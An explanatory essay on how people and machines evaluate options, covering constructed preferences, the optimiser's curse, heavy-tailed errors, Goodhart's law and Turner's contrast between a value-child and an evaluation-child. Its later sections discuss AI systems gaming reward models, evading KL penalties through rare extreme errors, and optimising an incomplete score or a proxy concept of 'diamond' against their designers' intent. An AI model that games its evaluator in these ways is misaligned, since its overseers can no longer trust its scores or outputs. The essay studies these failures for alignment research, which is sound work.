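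The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden apply this doubt to their own field. Many behavioural economists write as though every person had an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which psychological errors keep the person from acting on, and they try to work out what this agent would choose. Infante and his co-authors argue that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. They discuss a cafeteria customer who takes whichever food is at the front of the display, cake on some days and fruit on others. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might still feel like cake when the cake was at the front. Good reasoning doesn't rule this out, so an economist who calls it a mistake has already assumed that a true preference can't depend on where the food is.

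The argument shows that correcting a person's reasoning needn't leave one consistent set of preferences, but some preferences may still be stable. The monkeys in the juice experiments kept almost exactly the same exchange rate between two juices when the range of offers changed. No wording would persuade Dana to give up her brother's degree for a slightly shorter drive. People probably construct their answers most freely when the options are close or unfamiliar, or when they have to convert one kind of quantity into another, such as a chance into a price.

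Someone whose preferences are constructed can still misjudge the odds, give false reasons for what she did, or make a series of trades that leaves her with less of something she wants. Participants who chose the 7.5-cent symbol over the 25-cent one were also wrong. The experimenters had asked them to pick the more valuable symbol, so the correct answer didn't depend on any hidden preference. For the two bets, however, there may be no fact about whether the choice or the price was the mistake.

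### Ant larvae as evidence

Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a director" talks as though she has discovered something about her values. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* takes this literally and describes a person as having a picture of her own values, which she updates much as she would update a map.

Beliefs need evidence, and facts about the world don't by themselves settle what someone should care about. The theory treats reward as the evidence, as when Dana's dread on Sunday evenings lowered her opinion of the job. Its proponents illustrate it with a woman or man eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. The beliefs change in four steps:

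1. The food tastes good. The pleasure is a reward, so the diner concludes that escamoles are good.
2. Someone explains that they are ant larvae. The diner imagines the larvae squirming and feels disgust, a negative reward, and thinks less of the dish.
3. Someone else mentions that they are very healthy. The diner already values health, so the dish goes up again, by as much as the speaker seems trustworthy. This step needs no new reward.
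4. The diner reflects that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust would probably have come either way, so it reveals little about the diner's values, and the dish recovers some of what it lost in the second step.

Statisticians call the last step explaining away: evidence for one cause becomes weaker when another cause would account for it. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the diner starts with a 20% belief that eating larvae is bad by his own values. If it is bad, he would feel disgust 90% of the time, and if it is fine, only 10% of the time. Once he feels disgust,

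chance that it is bad = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

Suppose he realises that he would feel disgust at insects 80% of the time even if eating them were fine by his values. Replacing the 0.1 with 0.8 gives a 22% chance that eating them goes against his values, barely above where he started. He may still feel queasy at the next mouthful, but he no longer has much reason to trust the feeling.

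A person can be wrong about their values only if there is something to be wrong about. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values to a strange object in a computer-generated video. The object exists only on the screen, yet a viewer can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there in the next shot. There is an object to learn about because "one object, seen from many angles" describes the video much more briefly than a list of every image would. Values are real in the same way if one consistent set of them describes a person's rewards more briefly than a list of the rewards would.

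A well-fed rat dislikes very salty water, but one short of salt likes it. It is simpler to say that the rat always values having the right amount of salt in its body than to say that its values change with every meal, because one rule then covers all its reactions.

The same test separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Parenthood can alter what a person finds rewarding for years. If no single set of values describes her well both before and after, her values have changed. A man who thinks he wants power may find that he can't bear to trample on his colleagues. If he would have felt the same at any earlier time, he has only learned something about his values. The theory treats a drug rush as faulty evidence about a person's values. Similarly, when half of a television screen turns blue, a viewer who knows how televisions break doesn't conclude that the object on screen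 has turned blue.

This is the clearest account so far of how an evaluator could be wrong about values without consulting an ideal version of itself. People are wrong about their values when their beliefs about them don't match the set of values that best describes their rewards. But the account depends on the empirical claim that a person's rewards fit some consistent set of values, and *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* accepts that this could be false. Evidence that people judge money relative to what else is on offer, and remember pain by its worst and last moments, suggests that a good description of their rewards would have to include many quirks of context. It isn't obvious which quirks would be part of a person's values and which would be faults in the reward signal.

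Some readers of the essay raised this problem. One observed that plenty of people say "I love this drug" and mean it. Whether someone counts the rush as interference or as real liking may depend on how she feels about being a drug user, which is itself an evaluation. Another reader pointed to upbringing. A child with hard-working, puritan friends may come to find duty rewarding, while the same child with parents who loved puzzles would have found solving them rewarding. Each adult's rewards would be consistent, but the two would end up with different apparent values, and neither could tell from the rewards alone whether the upbringing had revealed those values or created them.

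### Reflection without a destination

Saying that people learn about their values implies that there is something to learn and that their beliefs get closer to it over time. Byrnes agrees that desires change as people think and gain experience, but he doubts that they converge.

In his account, the brain gives every thought a score, which he calls its valence. A plan with a positive score tends to stay in mind and lead to action, while one with a negative score tends to drop out. The scores come ultimately from innate drives, such as hunger, the avoidance of pain and the wish to be liked, and spread through learning from one thought to others that often accompany it. Careful reflection works the same way. When a person wonders what is right, she may imagine a suffering child, ask what her friends would think, and tell herself not to rush. Her brain scores each thought, and she keeps thinking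 if the scores conflict.

When a person reflects on what she wants, she can come to like a way of thinking, and that changes how she thinks from then on. Her conclusion can therefore depend on which thought comes first, whereas what follows from a mathematician's axioms doesn't depend on the order in which she proves things. Suppose Leo is deciding whether to leave university to study the piano. If he first thinks he should trust his gut, he imagines himself on stage, feels thrilled and decides to leave. The decision feels right, so he trusts his gut more. If he first thinks he should be careful, he works out what pianists earn, decides to stay and is glad he was careful. Both versions of Leo have reflected, and both approve of how they did it. He might also go back and forth for ever without settling on an answer.

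Byrnes expects that even if reflection always led to a stable conclusion, different people would reach different ones. Almost everyone has the same kinds of innate drives, but some people feel compassion or the need for approval much more strongly than others. These drives often conflict on moral questions, so a difference in their strength could change a person's answer.

No one has demonstrated any of this by following people as they reflect, and how much their conclusions depend on the path they take is an empirical question. Proponents of the evidence theory can also give up the idea of a single final answer. One of them replied to a reader that people value many different things, and that some parts of a person's picture of her values may represent something real while others don't. If Leo would come to mind a lonely old age however he reflected, he can be wrong about that today, but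 he may not be able to be wrong about the piano if his view of it would depend on how he reflected.

Byrnes's own view allows for a modest kind of error, in which a person makes a snap judgement that she would reverse after thinking about the details. For example, someone who dislikes "religion" might condemn a harmless festival without picturing it. What counts as a correction depends on where she started and how she went on thinking. Byrnes also denies that the lack of a final answer makes choices arbitrary. The wish to see justice done and the wish to sit down both come from a person's drives, but the absence of a higher standard gives her no reason to choose sitting down over justice.

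### The options that come to mind

These theories all concern how a person scores options, but her values may also show in which options she thinks of. Aronowitz describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in separating meat from dairy and feels no guilt about mixing them. But she still thinks of a day as ending at sunset, and when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" Someone who asked "spicy or mild?" might end up with a different lunch, even if she liked each food as much as Masha does.

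Aronowitz calls a person's way of dividing up the possibilities a state space. A program's designer can choose one to suit the program's goal, and a measure from research on planning shows how:

value of a division = expected value of the plan it leads to − cost of using it

Another of her characters, Hamza, cares about birds and always picks the option that seems to harm them least. He needs new windows, so he compares single panes with double panes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that windows with a visible coating kill one bird a year, while those with a transparent coating kill ten if they are single and nine if they are double. Four in five windows of each kind have the transparent coating. Single panes then kill 8.2 birds a year on average and double panes 7.4, so he orders double panes and takes whatever coating the shop sends. By asking one more question, about the coating, he could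 have cut the deaths to one a year, saving another 6.4 birds. He knew that coatings matter and he scored his two options correctly, but he divided the windows by panes instead of by coating, so the best choice was not among his options.

On the usual view, Hamza values birds and should change how he thinks about windows. Aronowitz thinks that if he regularly fails to draw the distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about them. He could become consistent by changing how he divides his options, or by admitting that he doesn't care about birds as much as he says. In a second case, Zaid has no interest in birds but spends a lot of time with a brother who loves them, and gradually picks up his brother's way of dividing up the world. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure readers will agree.

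Aronowitz's evidence is indirect. People divide what they see into separate events partly according to their background. French speakers, for instance, more often mark a new event when someone in a film changes direction, while German speakers tend to treat the whole movement as one event. Memories keep these boundaries and can be slow to change. A person's old values could therefore plausibly survive in how she plans, but Aronowitz knows of no experiment that has looked for this.

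Many divisions presumably have nothing to do with values. It would be odd to say that French speakers care more about corners. Aronowitz answers that a division carries information about values to the extent that it would suit some goals better than others, and "meat or dairy?" suits someone who keeps the dietary laws. This explains where Masha's question came from, but asking it may now be only a habit. If she caught herself asking it, laughed and ordered a cheeseburger, it would be hard to argue that part of her still cared. But if she then couldn't enjoy the burger, Aronowitz's description would fit her better than her own.

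## Why searching harder makes small evaluation errors matter more

Hamza missed the best windows because he never thought of them, so he would have done better to consider more options. This is often good advice, but if his estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, he is likely to have overrated the window he ranks highest. The more windows he compares, the more he is likely to have overrated it.

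### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The option with the highest estimated value is overestimated on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its estimate is too high. In their simplest case, a person compares three options that are all worth zero. Her estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so on average she expects 0.85 from the option she picks and gets nothing. With 30 options, she would expect about 2.

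She is disappointed, but she hasn't chosen badly, because every option was worth the same. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1 because of a simulation error. The curse is therefore more persistent than it first seemed, but it still fades as the options become easier to tell apart.

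How much of a high score should she believe? Suppose that

score = true value + error

and that value and error are independent, both with a normal distribution centred on zero. A score of 4 could come from a value of 4 with no error, a value of 1 with an error of 3, or any other pair that adds up to 4. A pair becomes less likely as this sum grows:

value² / (2 × variance of values) + error² / (2 × variance of errors)

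The likeliest pair makes the sum as small as possible, which it does by dividing the score between value and error in proportion to their variances. With normal distributions, the likeliest value is also the average one, so

expected value at score s = s × variance of values / (variance of values + variance of errors)

If both variances are 1, an option is worth half its score on average. The best of 10 options scores about 2.2 and is worth 1.1, while the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The wider search roughly doubles her disappointment, which is the gap between score and worth, but it also roughly doubles the value of what she gets, so she should keep looking as long as it takes little effort.

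The curse can make a sensible person look like a wishful thinker. Someone who views ten flats and takes the one she likes most will tend to be disappointed, even if she judges flats accurately on average. The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017) describes research finding that the less certain people were about the value of their options, the more likely they were to overestimate the one they chose. Studies of affective forecasting have found only small errors about good events, but the researchers picked the events. People's forecasts should be more optimistic for an option they have picked themselves from a long list.

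### One flaw in a thousand

Suppose each option also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a flaw that adds 20 to its score and nothing to its worth. The flaw might be a sales pitch that works especially well on this evaluator. Ordinary options hardly ever score above 6, so a flawed option gets the highest score whenever there is one. If only one option is flawed, it is worth zero on average, the same as an option picked at random.

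| Options searched | Chance that at least one is flawed | Worth of the chosen option without flaws | Worth with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 options, there is a 37% chance that none has the flaw. The winner is then worth 2.3, which contributes about 0.84 to the average. The rest comes from searches that find several flawed options, because the best of those usually has some value.

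The flaw is tiny by ordinary standards. It raises the average score by 0.02, so a test on a few dozen random options would almost certainly miss it. Someone who had made twenty choices, each from ten options, would have an 82% chance of never having encountered it. She would have good reason to trust her judgement, but it would fail when a website offered her a thousand options at once.

She also couldn't tell when to stop. In the table, searching 100 options gives the best result, but that number depends on how common the flaw is, which she doesn't know. She can't tell from the scores either, because they keep rising while the worth falls. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same point about general-purpose AI systems, whose developers can't work out in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm.

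In this example, searching further undoes part of the damage. About ten of 10,000 options have the flaw, and since it adds the same 20 points to each one's score, the best of the ten wins. That option is worth about 1.1, so she does only as well by searching 10,000 options as she would have done with ten. But if the flaws differed in size, the option with the largest flaw would tend to win, whatever it was worth.

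### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while heights are light-tailed, since nobody is three times as tall as average. When two heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens to the options an evaluator scores above a threshold as that threshold keeps rising. If the errors are light-tailed, as with a normal distribution, and there is no upper limit on how good an option can be, the average true value of the remaining options grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average falls back to that of all options, so an extremely selective search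 does no better than picking at random. Both results assume that the size of the error is independent of the option's true value. The heavy-tailed result also requires the errors to be "subexponential", a slightly stricter condition that most familiar heavy-tailed distributions meet.

For example, suppose true values are normal with a variance of 1, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. An error above 10 then occurs in one of every 1,000 options, while a true value above 5 occurs in only about one of every 3.5 million. An option that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary one that the evaluator has badly misjudged. The average true value of options scoring above a high threshold t is roughly 3/t, which is 0.3 for a threshold of 10 and 0.03 for a threshold of 100. If the errors were instead normal with a variance of 1, options scoring 10 would have an average true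 value of 5.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. In that range, a higher score tends to mean a worse result on the goal.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in a safeguard that AI developers use. Developers train a model to produce outputs that score well, but they penalise it for behaving too differently from the model they started with. They usually measure the difference with KL divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty guarantees very little. In the example above, the original model produces an output with an error above a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts. If training raises that to once in 100,000, the average score goes up by at least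 10, but the outputs are no more useful than before. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003, because the new model behaves almost exactly like the old one.

Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy-tailed errors in two reward models, which are programs trained to predict which outputs people will rate higher. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, and one test was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found no extreme scores. These results are mildly reassuring, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. They are also weak evidence about people, whose worst errors may come from things like cults and frauds that no random sample would include.

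Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on an option's true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in a footnote. Suppose an evaluator scores very good and very bad options perfectly, but its scores for options worth between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for options of every value. Yet a score above 6 is more than a million times likelier to come from one of these middling options than from an option worth more than 6. As the threshold rises, the average worth of the options above it approaches 1 (not zero, as the footnote says) but never exceeds it, because middling options worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and value may also explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimising too hard against a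 reward model lowers true quality, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

### What the score leaves out

An evaluation can also mislead by leaving something out, even if it measures everything else perfectly. Dana's salary figure was exact but didn't account for the drive. Employers often have to pay more to fill jobs with long hours or awkward locations, so if she sorted a thousand vacancies by salary, those jobs would probably be overrepresented at the top of the list.

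Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this problem with a machine that changes the world to raise a score covering only some of what its owner values. In their example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so the algorithm maximises only revenue plus engagement quality.

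Suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the algorithm shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the two things it measures, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. The algorithm continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to about 14, less than at the start. Its own score rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.

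Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete score for long enough leaves the machine's owner arbitrarily badly off. One condition is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses. The second is that something the score omits can fall far enough to do serious harm. In the example above, the harm is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The result also requires the machine to raise its score as far as possible, and few people do that with their salaries.

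One way to avoid this is to have the machine leave everything outside the score unchanged. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, but someone has to know what to protect. Another is for the owner to revise the score as conditions change, for example by adding diversity when the feed reaches 5 on everything, but she has to do this before the machine has moved too far.

A score can also go wrong by counting something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose score gives a small reward for a step that matters only because it leads to a goal. Suppose a woman repeatedly saves for 100 weeks to pay for a trip worth 100 points, averaging one point a week. If she also gives herself 5 points, a twentieth of the trip's value, for every week her savings account is full, the highest-scoring plan is never to travel, because she can then collect those 5 points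 every week.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The general name for these problems is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The regressional form is the optimiser's curse. Because a proxy measures the goal imperfectly, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. The team still does better than if it picked at random.

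In the extremal form, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who had learned from ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading would badly underestimate the damage from a storm. This form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because observations in the ordinary range don't show that the relationship will fail.

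Both of those forms can arise just from choosing among existing options. The causal form arises when someone changes the proxy directly. Students who know more usually get higher marks, but a teacher who raises their marks doesn't increase what they know. A person can do this to her own evaluator, for example by taking a drug to lift her mood because a good mood has usually meant that her life was going well.

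The adversarial form requires another agent with different aims. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The flaws in the one-in-a-thousand example were accidents, but a salesman who knows about the flaw can put it in every option he shows.

One case can involve several of these forms. Someone who visits a dozen religious groups and joins the one that seems most welcoming has probably overestimated its warmth (regressional). The group may also be so welcoming that his experience of ordinary friendliness doesn't help him judge it (extremal), and its leaders may have planned the welcome to win him over (adversarial). Lowering his expectations of the group a little would correct only the first problem.

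### Discounting high scores

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that they call "disciplined skepticism". Before comparing options, the person estimates how much true values usually vary and how reliable her scores are. She then moves each score towards the average, moving less reliable scores further. When value and error have the same variance, she moves every score halfway. This removes the average disappointment if her assumptions are right, but it doesn't change her choice, because the scores stay in the same order.

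The choice can change when some scores are less reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The box marked 60 has the highest label, but that label is one of the unreliable ones.

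The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so only about 7% of the variation in the labels seems to reflect real differences between the boxes. The best estimate for the box marked 60 is 48.6 plus 7% of the 11.4 difference, or about 49 coins, so the box marked 50 is slightly better. In fact, the reader had put 45 coins in each of the other nine.

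This remedy depends on knowing how the evaluator fails. Anyone can calculate how two dice behave, but people seldom know that much about their own errors. In the example with the flaw, someone who believed that all her errors were normal would halve the flawed option's score from 20 to 10 and still choose it over an ordinary one with an adjusted score of 2.3. If she knew about the flaw, she would realise that an ordinary option has practically no chance of scoring 20, subtract the extra points and get almost the full benefit of a wide search.

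Her assumptions may even share the flaw, because they come from the same mind. A recruit who wonders how often such loving groups turn out well will think of other groups that seemed loving to him, and he may have misjudged those in the same way. *Goodhart's Curse* warns that a very wide search will find large flaws in a person's prior assumptions, or in her estimates of her own reliability, just as it finds flaws in the scores. The *AISC team report*, by a group that studied gentler forms of optimisation, adds that the best-looking options are usually very different from the ones people have data about. To judge those options, she has to rely mostly on assumptions that nobody has checked in such cases.

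Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning solves the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but he changed his mind in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. A Bayesian's beliefs imply that she won't be systematically disappointed, but those beliefs may be wrong, and more evidence may not correct them if the truth isn't among the possibilities she has considered. Demski prefers to require calibration, which means that she can't predictably improve her estimates by moving all the high ones up or down. Someone who notices from her records that her favourites always disappoint can become calibrated without knowing why. But she can only do this for scores she has seen often, so it doesn't protect her from the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

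Demski also doubts that uncertainty about values makes a person cautious enough. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 60% chance that what she really wants is professional standing, and a 40% chance that it is time with her family. A job abroad would score 10 on standing and 0 on family, for a weighted average of 6. A job nearby would score 5.5 on both. She takes the job abroad because its average is higher, and if what she really wanted was time with her family, she gets none. One reply to Demski was that real values include steep losses. If having no time with her family counts as −20 instead of 0, the job abroad averages −2 and she stays. This is a good reply as long as she knows which outcomes carry the steep losses.

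### When a faulty evaluator is good enough

Most everyday choices involve only a few options. In a search of ten, the flaw in the earlier example lowers the value of the chosen option by about 0.01 points on average, which is too little to worry about. But the number of options isn't always obvious. A man who rewrites a speech fifty times, each time keeping the version that sounds better to him, has searched through fifty speeches, though he never compared more than two at once. A short list also offers little protection if someone else wrote it. If a seller who knows about the flaw puts one flawed option among a buyer's ten, the buyer will almost certainly choose it, and on average it will be worth nothing. People who want to search widely can limit how hard they push for the highest score.

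Familiar options are safer because the person has seen how similar ones turned out. If their scores are usually too high, she can correct for that, and, as *Embedded Agency* points out, typical options tend to avoid the extremal form of the problem. She should be careful with an option that scores far above anything she has tried. It may be the best thing she has ever come across, but she has no record of how reliable such scores are.

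Searching widely is safe, even among unfamiliar options, if an evaluator's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the options' value. It is safer still if the errors have a fixed limit, like the 10 points in Dana's case, because the most she can lose by choosing the top-scoring offer is then the same whether she compares three offers or a million.

The discouraging result about heavy tails applies only when errors have a much heavier tail than true values do. For an investor, one company in a thousand may return more than all the rest combined. If her errors are small by comparison, a very high score is good evidence that she has found that company, and she should look at as many companies as she can.

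## Whether a mind can guard against its own evaluation errors

Searching hard for options that an evaluator scores highly tends to turn up its mistakes, but people seldom look for whatever would fool them most. Dana could ask the most persuasive recruiter she knows to spend a weekend convincing her that some job is perfect. By Sunday evening she would probably rate that job above any she has ever considered. But on Friday the plan doesn't appeal to her, even though she can predict that rating.

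People may be safe from their own evaluation errors only because they think too slowly to search very far. If so, a faster mind with the same evaluator would be at risk. Or a mind may be able to use a flawed evaluator to avoid that evaluator's flaws, as Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*. Turner argues that the danger comes mainly from building minds that aim for a high score from the evaluator.

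### The boy who works and the boy who pleases

Turner imagines a mother whose son is getting into trouble at school. She can make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. Turner calls the first kind of son a value-child and the second an evaluation-child.

At first the two boys behave alike. The evaluation-child imagines his mother rating his plans and chooses the one she rates highest, which usually involves doing his homework. As he gets cleverer, he notices her crush on the gym teacher. Plans that keep him near the gym now get a slightly higher rating, so he spends more time there and a little less on his work. Much later, he discovers that if he writes certain meaningless symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at the right angle, the imagined mother's rating jumps from the usual 8 or 9 to 10 million. He has no reason to be disappointed,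 because a high rating is all he wanted.

The value-child also compares plans and can misjudge them. One morning his friends are talking about a video game before class. He predicts that listening would make him daydream about the game during maths and learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. If he thought of a trick that would merely convince him he was working hard, he would have no reason to try it, because he could see that it involved no work.

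The evaluation-child is a grader-optimiser, an agent whose goal is a high score from an evaluator instead of what the evaluator should measure. The evaluator can be the agent's own. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimiser, because he wants to have fun. He would be one if he only wanted to find the plan he would rate as most fun. He would then be satisfied with a plan that led to a dull day, as long as he expected a wonderful one when he thought about it.

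An agent trained with an evaluator doesn't necessarily become a grader-optimiser, an agent that aims for high evaluations. For example, a boy whose mother praises him for working hard may come to care about the work or about the praise.

### How exact a value has to be

If the mother chooses the evaluation-child, her judgement must be sound for every plan he could think of, because he will look for any plan she misjudges. Turner thinks the value-child's values can be much rougher. He describes a value as a collection of influences on a person's decisions, each active only in some circumstances. A person's fondness for sweets might consist of thousands of small rules, such as reaching for a sweet when they see one, or planning a trip to the shop when they are hungry. If they lost the rule that makes their mouth water when they hear the word "sweets", they would still be fond of sweets.

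A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. Even a terrible influence may do little damage if the person knows about it. Turner describes a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this beforehand, he can stay away and try to change.

Rough values are still vulnerable to a faulty concept, which can affect all of a person's rules at once. If someone replaced the idea of sweets with the idea of flowers throughout the man's rules, he would eat flowers when he was hungry. Losing one small rule, by contrast, would leave the others guiding him toward the same things as before.

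Turner also objects to the common description of a rational agent as one that maximises its values, as if values were a machine for scoring plans. He thinks values direct a person's thinking by influencing what she thinks about next, how long she thinks about it and when she stops. If she instead searched for whatever most strongly excited the part of her brain that responds to sweets, she would probably find something bizarre, and she might never get any sweets.

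### How an evaluator can reject a search

Thinking has consequences, so a person can evaluate a way of thinking as she would any other plan, by predicting where it will lead and judging how much she would like the result.

Suppose a woman has the one-in-a-thousand flaw described earlier, which adds 20 points to the score of a worthless option, but these options are now scams, and she loses 20 points if she chooses one. She is deciding whether to compare ten offers or a thousand. With ten, she has a 1% chance of meeting a scam and gains about 0.9 points on average. With a thousand, she has a 63% chance of meeting at least one. She knows that she would score it above every honest offer and choose it, so she would lose about 12 points on average. She therefore gives the plan "look at a thousand offers and take whichever I score highest" a low score and compares ten.

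She makes this decision with the same evaluator that would lead her to fall for the scam. Although she can't recognise a scam when she sees one, she can predict that a long search would lead her to one, and she already dislikes losing money. Many people use this defence. For example, a man who can't resist a good sales talk may turn down a free lunch because he knows a salesman will be there.

She should compare ten offers rather than a thousand if she thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that she has the flaw. Without the flaw, she would gain about 2.3 points from the long search and 1.1 from the short one, a difference of only 1.2. With it, the long search would leave her more than 12 points worse off than the short one.

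The exchange about Eval and U-ideal used similar reasoning, but with an ideal utility function that the mind tries to approximate. Turner thinks a mind doesn't need one. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that a plan that would trick it will produce fewer diamonds, and reject the plan for that reason.

This protection depends on how accurate the agent's predictions are. If the woman thinks there is a 5% chance she has the flaw, she will look at all thousand offers. Her estimate comes from the same mind as her scores, and she may underestimate the danger for the same reason she falls for scams.

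Turner accepts that a value-child will sometimes fool himself. One reader imagined the boy learning a little about the brain, deciding that surgery would cure his distractibility, and asking a friend to operate. The boy would overrate this plan and could die from it. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the boy had not been looking for a plan that he would overrate. If somebody explained the danger, the value-child would be glad to know, because dying would stop him from doing his homework, whereas the evaluation-child would care only about whether the explanation lowered his mother's rating.

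One desire can also mislead a person about whether a plan satisfies another. In Turner's example, someone who wants a golden laptop persuades himself that buying it will help other people by stimulating the economy, so his wish for luxury produces a plan that appeals to his generosity. Turner predicts that a sufficiently intelligent agent will settle such conflicts between its desires, but many intelligent people are very good at finding excuses for what they want.

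### People who search widely

One participant in the exchange about Eval and U-ideal doubted that people are as different from grader-optimisers as Turner suggests. A wide search can lead people to terrible plans too, and he thought he could talk himself into one. He asked whether it still makes sense to deny that someone is a grader-optimiser once they are searching widely enough.

Turner replied that what matters is why the person is searching. Suppose somebody offered to show a person the plan he would rate highest out of all possible plans. A grader-optimiser would want it immediately and carry it out. A person who wanted a good life might be curious about it, but he would suspect a trick and would not want to act on it.

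This shows that the two have different goals, but it doesn't show that the person is safe. A man who reads a hundred extremist manifestos to understand politics may become an extremist, just like a man who set out to be converted. His better motives make him less likely to seek out the most persuasive manifesto, but they don't make it any less persuasive if he reads it.

People only sometimes succeed in protecting themselves from their own errors, partly because they can't guard against weaknesses they don't know they have. The participants in the digital addiction experiment foresaw some of their bad choices and acted to prevent them, but they didn't foresee others.

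Another reader thought Turner was describing an immature mind. Suppose a pandemic closes the value-child's school and he moves to a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother. His old habits of avoiding distraction suited a classroom full of friends, but now he has cake, the sea and recorded lectures that he can put off watching. He will cope much better if he makes "work hard" an explicit goal and plans around the new distractions. But he can then try to maximise that goal. The reader feared that a powerful AI would go further and combine all its values into a single goal, much as a kind person might replace "don't kill" and "be a good friend" with one grand principle and do terrible things to serve it.

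A third reader replied that the boy would adopt the explicit goal only if his existing values led him to, and that those values would continue to influence him afterwards. He also doubted that many people who adopt a grand moral theory abandon their everyday values, since most of them go on making nearly all their decisions as before.

That is plausible for people, who can't easily rewrite their own minds, but an AI might be able to rewrite its own. Turner expects a reflective agent to refuse any increase in intelligence that it predicts would make it delude itself. Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, was less confident. He suspected that if people could edit their own brains, several would not be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves.

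### The designer's concept and the agent's

Steve Byrnes objected that an agent that never fools itself can still disappoint the person who built it. In his example, a programmer wants a machine to value diamonds, but the machine learns a different concept of "diamond" from hers and finds a clever way to make things that only it would call diamonds. The programmer would say that it had exploited a loophole, but the machine would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong. Byrnes concluded that the conflict between an agent and its evaluator had reappeared as a conflict between the machine's concept and the programmer's.

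In his essay, Turner responds to someone else's similar objection. He suggests that a child who likes mocha is not looking for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. A grader-optimiser benefits from its evaluator's errors because they are the easiest way to a high score, whereas a machine with a slightly different idea of diamonds gains nothing from the difference itself.

But the programmer can still end up with no diamonds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine counts a certain crystal as a diamond, and that it can make either 100 real diamonds or 101 crystals from the same materials. It will make only crystals because of the 1% difference in yield, even though it hasn't looked for a way to cheat her. Turner accepts that an AI with the wrong values could be disastrous, but he considers this a separate problem, which his argument doesn't solve.

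Turner and Byrnes later agreed that unclear writing had caused much of their dispute. Byrnes pointed out that it is almost true by definition that people do what their brains rate highly, but that not everyone thinks about how to get high ratings, which is roughly what a hedonist does. Turner had no objection to this.

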